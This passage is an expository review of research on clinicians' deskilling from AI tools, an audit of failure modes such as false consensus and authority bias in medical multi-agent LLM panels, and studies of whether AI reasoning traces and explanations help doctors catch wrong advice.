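| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

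Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse without AI than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the contrast with Poland, where doctors were still using the tool on other days when their unaided work was measured. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to the tool drawing boxes on the screen may search less carefully on days without it, then recover once they stop using it altogether. Rosenbluth mentions a small eye-tracking study consistent with this explanation, in which doctors using AI looked less at the edges of the picture. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors had a temporary lapse of attention rather than a lasting loss of skill.

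Both results could also hold if doctors lost skill only at finding very small growths. That would lower the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one, which excludes polyps under 5 mm. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on AI much, since they got no measurable benefit from it.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, and its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced group was even smaller, with 678 examinations before AI and 476 after it, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer in the last phase. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35% requires about 1,370 examinations in each phase.

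*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, in which 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. In Poland, by contrast, the centres with the best initial rates had lost the most. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The 2026 evidence makes a large and lasting loss less likely but does not rule out a small or temporary one.

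### Whether such losses matter

Doctors have lost skills before without harm to patients. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs the way doctors did before the stethoscope. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that the big question about deskilling is whether it matters. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, he says that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine".

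Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at The MetroHealth System, used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. About 15 to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

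Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that people must be able to supervise AI over the long term. Developers train a model on data from one period, and its performance can change as conditions change. He told Rosenbluth that even new ceiling lights can make its output completely wrong, and asked how he would detect the errors if he had lost the skill.

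A doctor's loss of unaided skill harms patients most when the tool performs badly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the tool marks 90 of every 100 adenomas and the doctor finds half of those it misses. Together they find 95. If she becomes half as good at finding unmarked adenomas, they find 92 or 93, a drop that few people would notice. But if a change in the lighting means that the tool marks only 50, they find 62 or 63, compared with 75 if she had kept her old skill.

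Ahmad's argument seems stronger, at least for now. Chehade's surgeons could let a skill go because better techniques solved the problems it had been needed for. The equivalent in colonoscopy would be a tool that reliably detects its own failures. A driver who can't read a map finds out when satellite navigation takes him to the wrong town, but a missed adenoma gives no sign at the time. Wachter himself sees a danger in the present transition, because a doctor used to AI may move to a hospital without it. He also doubts that individual doctors would notice their own decline.

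*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. If Wachter is right that doctors can't see their own decline, such surveys measure concern and are weak evidence of how much skill anyone has lost.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

The Polish doctors had decades of practice. Trainees who learn with AI may never develop the same unaided skill, a problem called never-skilling. This is harder to detect than skill loss in a trained doctor, whose results can be compared with her earlier detection rate. A trainee has no such baseline, and she could improve every month yet still end up less skilled than if she had trained without AI. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train one group with AI and another without it, then test both unaided.

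Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, describe how deskilling could happen. A resident normally reads the scans of a complicated fracture, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI system supplies the classification and the plan at once, the resident may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. The argument is persuasive, but it appears in an editorial, and Vaishya and Vaish have not tested it.

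The closest experiment was in software engineering. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. The quiz came straight after one task, so it measured what the engineers learned that day, not whether they would become competent over years of training.

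In colonoscopy, the little evidence available suggests that training with AI may improve doctors' later independent work rather than weaken it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally, and found better quality measures among those trained with AI. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that trainees and less experienced endoscopists detect more adenomas while using AI. The reviewers say the priority for future research is how training with AI affects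 their unaided work afterwards.

The Norwegian trial can't resolve this question either. Its inexperienced doctors had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before using the tool, and no comparison group learned without it.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct proposal is regular practice without AI. Wachter points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months so that they don't lose their skills by relying on autopilot. Rosenbluth reports that UC San Diego Health has invested in simulation training, which its chief clinical and innovation officer says could let doctors practise procedures without AI. Some medical schools have considered banning AI from the first years of training.

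The Polish study gives a reason for caution about AI-free days. If AI did cause the fall in adenoma detection there, it did so even though the doctors performed nearly half of their later examinations without the tool. It may matter whether the practice comes with feedback. A doctor on an AI-free day does not learn which adenomas she missed, whereas a pilot in a simulator finds out at once that she handled an engine failure badly.

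Hospitals could also test unaided performance, but one doctor's detection rate is too noisy to be a useful measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before AI was introduced and as many from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. Testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already located the adenomas would be faster, but it would measure only how well they spot adenomas on screen, not how well they steer the camera.

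Vaishya and Vaish propose periodic "AI-off" assessments for trainees. Trainees would diagnose a case and plan the treatment alone, then see the AI's recommendation and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Examiners would also give them cases in which the AI and an expert disagree, and simulations in which the clinical findings should lead them to override the AI.

Some medical schools already teach this kind of critique. According to the AAMC, the work of a curriculum committee at the University of Missouri included exercises in which students decide which parts of an AI model's output are accurate and which are invented. At George Washington University, Rohini Ganjoo sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. Wachter would like AI tools to occasionally test or coach their users instead of only giving answers.

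Hospitals have also begun to respond. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At the meeting Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health said that part of his job is to work out which skills clinicians need to keep.

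None of these proposals is backed by a trial showing that it preserves clinicians' unaided skill. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Aviation takes the problem seriously enough to test pilots, but that doesn't show the same schedule would work for doctors. Teaching critique may not be enough either, because the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had already studied it and still did worse with flawed advice.

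### From finding polyps to weighing a panel's advice

A doctor looking for adenomas searches a video for a target that is either there or not, and a laboratory later confirms what she removed. Deciding when our patient with the bleeding ulcer should restart apixaban instead requires weighing risks against each other, and no laboratory test can show whether the decision was right.

A panel of agents might therefore damage skill more than a detection tool does, because it takes over the reasoning as well as the search. A doctor who reads the panel's summary every morning may stop routinely reading the nurses' notes, where the ibuprofen was recorded. But the panel might also do less damage, because she still makes dozens of decisions a day without it, and these give her practice. The Polish result doesn't show which is more likely.

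Evidence from office work is in some ways closer. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This at least shows that people can forget procedures as well as lose habits of looking, although the accountants had far longer to forget than the doctors in Poland.

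It is still a hypothesis that doctors lose skill by relying on a panel of AI agents. This would be harder to test than deskilling in colonoscopy because hospitals keep no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate for treatment plans. Researchers would have to ask doctors to write plans for a set of standard cases before their hospital introduced the panel and again a year later, have experts score both sets of plans, and do the same at a hospital without a panel.

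## An audit of agreement among medical AI agents

When several agents agree on a recommendation, a doctor may assume that they have checked one another's work. Most evaluations score only the final answer, so they can't show whether this happened. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) also examined the agents' discussions. Their method, MedAgentAudit, uses a separate AI agent to look for ten kinds of failure while a panel of agents works on a case. They ran it on six multi-agent designs, using models from 2025. Where agents had a chance to revisit their opinions, at least one merely repeated itself in 98.42% of cases.

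### How the audit worked

The six designs organise the discussion differently. MDAgents sends easy questions to a single agent and harder ones to a panel. In MedAgents and ColaCare, specialist agents write opinions, another agent merges them, and the specialists review the result until they agree or run out of rounds. MAC has general medical agents debate under a supervisor. ReConcile has no central agent, and its agents read one another's answers and then hold a vote weighted by confidence. In HealthcareAgent, reviewers check a preliminary analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.

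To find out what goes wrong in such discussions, the researchers collected 3,600 logs, 100 for each combination of design and question set. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them alongside the correct answers and labelled each error it found, quoting the passage that showed it. Two clinical experts merged these labels into ten failure types. Two experts then independently searched 360 other logs. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and neither found an error outside the ten types. This second search was important because GPT-5.2 had proposed the original labels and might have missed some kinds of error.

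For the main run, Zhu and colleagues took 100 new questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets contain only text: medical licensing questions (MedQA), questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) and harder specialist questions (MedXpertQA). The others pair questions with pathology images (PathVQA) or radiology images (VQA-RAD and SLAKE). Each design answered all 600 questions with each of four models, for a total of 14,400 cases. All agents in a case ran on the same model.

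The auditor was Gemini-3-Flash. It read the question and the discussion so far at fixed points, judged whether a particular failure had occurred, and gave its reasons. The panel never saw these verdicts. To check the auditor, the researchers sampled 20 positive and 20 negative verdicts for each failure type. Three medical experts judged each of the 400 cases without knowing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view counted as correct. They agreed with 194 of the 200 negative verdicts but only 152 of the 200 positive ones, so the auditor was stricter than the experts.

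| Failure | Audited cases affected | Positive verdicts the experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation that the case does not support | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| Ignoring the image or other required input | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong specialists for the question | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| Specialist role without specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Repetition of initial views | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
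| Conflict left unresolved in discussion | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
| Correct minority view suppressed | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Contradictory reasons ignored | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| Self-contradiction between rounds | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |

### From a misread label to a unanimous wrong answer

In one PathVQA case, an agent looked at a photograph of a specimen and chose the correct answer, A. But it had mistaken the specimen's label for a "surgical clamp" and thought the picture showed an operation. A test that scored only answers would have marked this agent right. The later discussion built on this misreading, and the panel unanimously chose B.

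The auditor found unsupported observations like the clamp in 16.63% of cases. They were much more common in cases with images, where the rate ranged from 8.35% with Gemini-3-Flash to 58.05% with Qwen3-VL, a small open model. The Gemini figure may be too low, because the auditor was the same model and could misread an image in the same way. With text alone, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 1.11%. A hospital using a strong model on written records might therefore see far fewer of these errors than the overall figure suggests.

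The other agents seldom used discussion to correct a bad first reading. One PubMedQA question was about a study that compared ultrasound guidance with guidance by anatomical landmarks. Ultrasound made no difference in 188 patients and helped only in a subgroup of 52, so the correct answer was "maybe". A reviewing agent kept repeating the subgroup's result as if it answered the whole question. In another case, however, the reviewer rightly pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two in which the breathing tube had entered the oesophagus.

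An agent that was right the first time may have nothing to add, so repetition isn't always a fault. It occurred in 99.02% of cases on MedQA, where the panels were mostly right, and 98.51% on MedXpertQA, where they were mostly wrong. A doctor therefore can't use repetition to tell a good answer from a bad one, and shouldn't count each repetition of an opinion as further evidence for it.

Giving an agent a specialist's title did not ensure specialist reasoning. In 42.73% of cases, at least one agent failed to provide the expertise its role required. For example, an internal medicine agent called a specimen "reddish" and "moist" but did not assess bleeding or blood vessels. The 42.73% figure includes MAC and ReConcile, whose agents have no specialty, and HealthcareAgent, where the rate was 91.44%. In the three designs that do assign specialties, the rate was about 44.5%. The true rate could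 be much lower, since the experts confirmed only 12 of 20 positive verdicts.

Some panels also lacked the right specialist. On PathVQA, the two designs that recruit specialists for each question chose unsuitable ones in 78.69% of cases. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents assigned specialists in radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but no pathologist.

The agent that writes the joint answer can then show authority bias, which means accepting a view because of who gave it or how impressive it sounds, without checking the evidence. In a case with a pelvic CT scan, two specialists stuck with answer A, but this agent chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. Deferring to the radiologist might be sensible in a hospital, but here all the specialists were the same model, so the "Radiology" agent had no extra experience.

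Following the majority can fail too. On a brain scan, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Two other agents read them as normal, and the joint answer followed the majority. The panel needed to look at the scan again, because a general rule of deferring to the radiology agent would bring back authority bias, even though it would have given the right answer here. The auditor found that a panel had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases.

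Agents may choose the same answer for incompatible reasons. In one case, three specialists chose option E, but each applied a different rule for judging how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The merging agent treated this as a difference in terminology. A vote count would have shown perfect agreement, although at least two of the specialists must have used the wrong rule.

### What the percentages count

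Some of these percentages are case-level rates, meaning the share of audited cases in which a failure occurred at least once. Others are step-level rates, meaning the share of individual checks that found the failure. A case with more checks has more chances to count as a failure.

HealthcareAgent and ReConcile had similar error rates per reading but different rates per case. The auditor checked one reading per case in HealthcareAgent and found unsupported observations in 10.90% of readings, so its rates per reading and per case were the same. ReConcile had three readings per case. Unsupported observations appeared in 10.58% of its readings, but 17.70% of its cases contained at least one.

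The same effect makes the case-level figure for repetition look more dramatic than it is. The auditor found repetition in 86.89% of individual checks. If a case had three independent checks at that rate, the chance of at least one finding repetition would be 1 − 0.1311³, or 99.8%, so a case-level rate of 98.42% is unsurprising. That rate also covers only 9,815 cases, because MDAgents has no step at which an agent revisits its opinion and about nine in ten MAC cases ended after one round, before any agent could repeat itself.

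Authority bias has a case-level rate of 28.76%, lower than its step-level rate at the first (35.30%), second (63.23%) or third (68.75%) synthesis step. The case-level rate can be lower because the step-level rates include only designs with a synthesis step, and the later ones include only cases that got that far. The case-level rate also covers designs that make a single final decision, such as HealthcareAgent, where the rate was 10.6%.

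The audit's figures don't establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that authority bias strengthens across rounds, though it may be true. Counts elsewhere in the audit imply that, of several thousand cases with a first synthesis, only about 310 reached a second and about 96 a third. Cases go on to another round because the agents still disagree, so the later figures come from a small and unusually difficult group. The bias may have been just as strong in those cases at the start. Testing this would require following the same 96 cases through all three syntheses.

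### What a unanimous answer is worth

False consensus is dangerous because unanimity among independent advisers is strong evidence, as the earlier example of four advisers showed. A majority is weaker evidence. Take five agents, each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942, or 94.2%.

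If five agents choose between two answers, and each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, a unanimous answer has a 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), or about 99.9%, chance of being correct. If four of the agents copy the first, all five always agree but are still right only 80% of the time.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens if the other four agents copy the first in some cases and work independently in the rest.

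| How often the four copy the first | Cases with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 99.9% |
| In one case in ten | 40% | 94.9% |
| In half of cases | 66% | 84.9% |
| Always | 100% | 80.0% |

If the agents copy one another in even one case in ten, about one unanimous answer in 20 is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 without copying. Copying always produces unanimity, while independent agents agree unanimously only a third of the time, so copied answers are over-represented among the unanimous ones. A doctor who sees only "all five agree" cannot tell whether the agents reached the answer independently.

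The audit's data show that agents can share errors before they communicate. ReConcile's three agents first read each case separately. With GPT-5.2 on VQA-RAD, the auditor found unsupported observations in 35 of 300 readings. Independent errors would have affected about 31 of the 100 cases, but these affected only 21. Part of this overlap arises because some images are hard for any reader, and using the same model for all three agents probably adds to it.

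At least 23% of the answers that all of ColaCare's reviewers accepted in the first round were wrong. ColaCare starts a new round unless every reviewer accepts the merged conclusion, and the number of checks implies that at most 80 of its 2,395 valid cases went beyond the first round. It answered 616 cases wrongly. Even if all 80 disputed cases were among these, every reviewer had accepted the other 536 wrong answers in the first round.

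### Limits of the audit

The audit used benchmark questions, which list possible answers and usually include all the facts the agents need. Patients' records don't list possible answers, and they usually lack some of the facts. The summary that our patient's agents used left out her ibuprofen, so an auditor who compared their discussion with that summary would have found nothing missing. Zhu and colleagues also note that systems that search for publications, use tools or order tests may fail in ways their ten types don't cover.

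The choice of models also limits how far the results apply to multi-agent systems in general. ReConcile was designed for a panel of different language models, but the audit ran it with one model in every role. This made the comparison with a single model fairer, but it removed the main reason to expect independent errors. A panel of models from several companies might do better, although those models could still share some mistakes.

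The auditor's strictness probably inflates several of the rates, but reducing them all by a quarter would be too simple a correction. For unsupported observations, the experts confirmed 13 of 20 positive verdicts and found two failures among 20 negative ones. The auditor gave a negative verdict on about 90% of readings, so misses at that rate would add up. Applying both proportions to all readings gives an estimated true rate of about 15.7%, higher than the 10.4% the auditor reported. That estimate depends heavily on two missed cases, but it shows that the auditor could be strict in the failures it flagged and still miss many others.

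The experts sometimes disagreed with one another, too. Their agreement was only moderate for authority bias, suppressed minority views and contradictory reasons, with Fleiss' kappa (a similar measure for three or more judges) between 0.41 and 0.50. They also knew the correct answer when they judged a discussion, which may have made its faults easier to see.

The audit also doesn't show how many wrong answers the failures caused, since a panel can reason badly and still choose correctly. It didn't include meetings of human specialists, who also defer to senior colleagues and repeat themselves. The failure rates may be bad compared with an ideal discussion but typical of an ordinary hospital meeting.

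Finally, no clinician used the panels' advice in the audit. The experiments on single advisers suggest that some clinicians would follow a unanimous wrong answer, but the audit can't show how many, or whether they would have caught the error by reading the discussion.

### Multi-agent systems compared with single models

A discussion with many faults could still be worthwhile if it produced better answers. Zhu and colleagues gave the same questions to each model on its own, with a plain instruction to answer. Adding up their counts across all datasets and models gives these totals:

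| System | Correct answers out of 2,395 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,765 | 73.7% |
| MAC | 1,780 | 74.3% |
| ColaCare | 1,779 | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | 1,773 | 74.0% |
| ReConcile | 1,763 | 73.6% |
| MedAgents | 1,755 | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | 1,681 | 70.2% |

Five of the six designs were within 15 answers of the single model, and the sixth, HealthcareAgent, was clearly worse. MDAgents could hardly have differed much from the single model, because it sent about 80% of its cases to a single agent.

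The differences between panels and single models were larger on some individual datasets than in the totals, and they went in both directions. On VQA-RAD, Gemini-3-Flash scored 69% alone and between 72% and 79% in the six panels. On PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 scored 77% alone and between 67% and 72% in the panels. Each of these figures comes from only 100 questions, so chance may account for some of the differences. These results give a hospital little reason to expect a panel to be more accurate than a single model on questions like these.

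The case for several agents is stronger when the work has several stages. Ge and colleagues tested their orchestrator on MedChain, a benchmark in which a system refers a patient to a department, orders tests, interprets them, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. A mistake at one stage carries over into the next. They used 2,023 cases and ran every agent system on GPT-5.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, their system averaged 0.511 across six measures, compared with 0.452 for GPT-5.2 alone and 0.470 for the best single agent, which alternated between reasoning and using tools.

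Much of the gain came from better test ordering. The overlap between the tests ordered and the reference list rose from 0.387 with GPT-5.2 alone to 0.482. Diagnosis improved much less, from 0.575 to 0.598. Another language model scored the diagnoses, and its scoring agreed closely with two clinicians in a separate check.

The orchestrator may succeed partly because it can return to the case record. When its first hypothesis was wrong, it went back in 83% of cases and eventually reached the correct diagnosis in 64%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' argument that agents should re-examine the evidence instead of continuing to talk. However, Ge and colleagues' system also retrieves guidelines and similar past cases, so its higher score doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having several agents. ColaCare, MDAgents and MedAgents scored slightly above GPT-5.2 alone on this benchmark, but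 below or about level with the best single agent. ReConcile scored 0.480, higher than that agent.

*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals more closely with treatment decisions like our patient's. The researchers used four written cases in which treating one condition could make another worse. A general practitioner agent set treatment goals, looked for conflicts between drugs and conditions, and either resolved them alone or called in specialist agents. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

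Wu and colleagues concluded that a single agent working through these steps could do as well as the panel. In one case, a 76-year-old patient had developed an ulcer from aspirin taken to prevent a stroke. The preferred solution was to replace the aspirin with clopidogrel. Only Qwen2.5 proposed this, both as a single agent and as a panel. The other models did not propose it, with or without specialists.

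The panel sometimes helped. For a man who needed urgent surgery two months after receiving a heart stent, Mistral covered 3 of the 6 recommended actions as a single agent and 5.5 as a panel (an imprecise action counted as half). Four cases are too few to show how often this would happen. The researchers also found that discussion sometimes introduced inaccurate details. In an earlier version, every specialist agent proposed a separate medication plan at the start, and the combined plan contained unnecessary drugs. The researchers then had the general practitioner agent call in specialists only for particular conflicts.

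Most of the remaining errors were omissions, such as leaving out a drug or a monitoring step. According to Wu and colleagues, clinicians working without decision support make the same kind of error in such cases. A panel that omits what its user is also likely to omit would be a poor safeguard, however well its specialists agree. The researchers did not test this with clinicians.

### Reading agreement and conflict

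Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis that still needs human validation. They suggest that clinicians check the symptoms, laboratory values and image findings the agents state against the original record before considering the conclusion. If an early finding is wrong, the clinician should correct it and run the system again, because further discussion among the agents would start from the same mistake. In the PathVQA case, a glance at the photograph would have been enough to catch the error.

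An agent's agreement counts as a second opinion only if the agent has gone back to the source and contributed something, such as new evidence, a missing fact or a challenge to an unsupported claim. An agent's specialist title should not increase trust unless its reasoning shows the relevant expertise. Clinicians should also look at the votes and the reasons for dissent, and judge a minority view by its evidence. These checks depend on an interface that shows clinicians the disagreement. They also take time, and nobody has tested whether clinicians who make them catch more errors.

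Zhu and colleagues recommend treating a question as unresolved, and leaving it to the clinician, when agents make claims that can't all be true. They also advise placing less confidence in an answer if agents support it for incompatible reasons or if it changes between rounds without new information. The final vote on the restart date was unanimous, but our nephrology agent had changed its vote without a new creatinine result, so the doctor should regard the date as still in dispute.

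## Whether explanations and reasoning traces help clinicians catch errors

To make the checks that Zhu and colleagues recommend, a doctor needs an account of how the system reached its answer that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. Physicians seem to like seeing an AI's steps. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians in the United States judged AI answers to 315 image-based cases. In 84.1% of cases, they preferred the reasoning trace of a model that used tools, such as literature search, over the trace of the same model without tools. But the model with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases, so many of the traces they preferred led to wrong answers.

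### What the physicians preferred

The cases came from licensing and specialty examinations and from collections such as the image quizzes of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had one correct answer and required an image, such as a scan or an electrocardiogram. Yan and colleagues gave every case to OpenAI's o3 with its tools, to o3 without them, and to GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning. o3 with tools is a single agent, not a panel, and newer models have overtaken this 2025 model.

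The physicians compared the two o3 traces for logic, use of evidence and clarity, without knowing which was which, and they could reject both. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The answer from o3 with tools came first in 48.9% of cases, o3 without tools in 32.1% and GPT-4o in 19.0%.

To find out why, Yan and colleagues reviewed the physicians' notes and the model's tool logs. In 44.9% of the 265 cases where physicians preferred the trace with tools, they did so mainly because the model cited a guideline or publication. In about a quarter, the model had pointed to the relevant part of the image, and in another quarter it had corrected its own mistake. When physicians rejected the trace, their most common complaint was that the model repeated itself without making progress, followed by its misapplying evidence it had found.

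Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the final answers against the known ones. o3 with tools was right in about 110 cases. Even if all of these were among the 265 cases with a preferred trace, about 155 preferred traces ended in a wrong answer.

Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance and a right answer ranked second or third as aversion. The totals in this table are calculated from their percentages.

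| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 110 | 70 |
| Right answers ranked second or third | 5 | 37 |
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |

The gap between 23.9% and 27.4% could easily be due to chance. Yan and colleagues report that the model with tools produced significantly fewer errors of trust, but they counted over-reliance and aversion together, and most of the difference comes from aversion.

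The forced ranking also inflates both counts. In at least 135 cases, both versions of o3 were wrong, and a physician who ranked one of them first counts as over-relying even if she would have used neither. When both versions were right, only one could come first, so the other counts as aversion. The 37 cases in the table are therefore weak evidence of distrust.

The study also measured what physicians said they would adopt, not what they did. One ranking criterion was whether an answer would persuade them to revise their original decision, but they had not recorded an original decision, and no patient was waiting for treatment. On the ward, a physician might not follow the well-referenced answer she ranked first or, if only one answer is on the screen, might accept one she would have ranked last.

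### A trace and an argument graph for the same patient

In one of the cases, a 24-year-old woman has had palpitations for an hour. Her pulse is regular at 194 beats a minute, her blood pressure is 104/70, and she has poorly controlled asthma. A model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for this rhythm. The reference answer is verapamil, which can also stop the rhythm.

o3 with tools also began with adenosine. According to its trace, it then noticed the asthma, searched for guidance on adenosine in asthmatic patients, and switched to a slow injection of verapamil with blood pressure monitoring. The trace describes adenosine as "strictly contraindicated" because it could cause the airways to tighten, and cites a 2015 American guideline.

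A doctor can confirm the asthma from the patient's notes in seconds, but she has to open the guideline to find out whether it is as absolute as it seems from the trace. She also has to read the electrocardiogram herself, because both recommendations depend on the model having identified the rhythm correctly, and verapamil can be dangerous in some other fast rhythms.

*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a more structured kind of explanation. A generator agent proposes a treatment and gives reasons for it. A verifier agent then asks set questions, such as whether there is evidence that the treatment works, whether it has side effects in this patient, and whether there are alternatives. If the proposal fails a question, the generator writes a new argument against the old one. A third agent turns the arguments into a graph, and a solver, which is an ordinary program rather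 than a language model, works out which arguments can be accepted together.

Hong and colleagues did not use the asthma case, but it makes a simple illustration. The graph would have three arguments:

- **Adenosine:** give adenosine, the standard treatment for this rhythm.
- **Asthma:** she has poorly controlled asthma, and adenosine could tighten her airways.
- **Verapamil:** give verapamil, which also treats this rhythm.

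The asthma argument attacks the adenosine argument. The two drug arguments attack each other because the system treats different treatments as competing. Nothing attacks the asthma argument, because it is a statement of fact and treatment arguments cannot attack statements of fact.

The solver accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. It therefore accepts the asthma argument, which defeats the argument for adenosine. Adenosine was the only argument against verapamil, so the solver accepts verapamil too. The two accepted arguments form the explanation that she should get verapamil because her asthma rules out adenosine.

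The graph makes it easy to see what the recommendation depends on. Suppose the doctor learns that the "asthma" was a wheeze in early childhood and removes that argument. Each drug is now attacked only by the other, so the solver accepts either as an option, but not both. With a written trace, she would have to work out for herself which later steps depended on the asthma.

But the graph treats every unanswered objection as decisive. Suppose the verifier also objects that verapamil can lower blood pressure, and the patient's is already on the low side. Both drugs now have an unanswered objection, so the system recommends neither. A doctor might reasonably decide that injecting verapamil slowly, with monitoring, makes the risk acceptable.

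Hong and colleagues conjecture that when the system finds no acceptable treatment, the model has made a reasoning error. They examined such cases and found an identifiable error in 63%. They do not report how many errors occurred when the system did recommend a treatment, and a doctor needs that figure to know how much reassurance a recommendation gives.

The graph can also accept more than one treatment. In Hong and colleagues' example, a young woman with migraine and a tremor needs a preventive drug. The solver rejects valproic acid because of its side effects and accepts both propranolol and verapamil. Many doctors would choose propranolol because it also treats tremor, but a graph made only of attacks cannot represent that extra benefit.

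The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. With GPT-4, it answered 83.3% of 300 MedQA questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step without the system. To measure explainability, Hong and colleagues trained another language model to predict the system's decision from its reasoning record. The predictions were correct in 91% of 100 examples, compared with 73% for step-by-step reasoning. This shows that the record leads clearly to the decision, but a record that argued clearly for the wrong drug would score just as well. No clinicians took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether the graph helps them catch errors.

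### Explanations attached to wrong advice

An explanation that helps people check advice should make them more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it is mainly persuading them. Researchers have to attach explanations to some wrong advice to distinguish these effects.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on AI explanations using pictures of skin conditions. Columbia DBMI summarised this experiment, and the full results show why physicians and the public seemed to respond so differently. Participants saw either an image classifier's prediction and confidence alone, or its prediction with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images.

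The 623 members of the public each had to distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles in 12 images, two of which the AI had labelled wrongly. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and the GPT-4V explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and 21.1 with the explanation, so the explanation mainly persuaded this group to accept the AI's answer.

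The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition from a picture without a list of options. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to clinical expertise, since medical students deferred more.

However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct diagnoses for a wrong AI prediction to change. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 across the group. At that rate, they would have diagnosed only about 44 of those cases correctly without AI, spread over four formats. The experiment could easily have missed a harmful effect, and it provides little evidence about physicians working on cases they can normally solve.

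The physicians were no more accurate with the GPT-4V explanations than with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanation and 25.8 points without it, although this difference could be due to chance. But the explanations did help them judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test.

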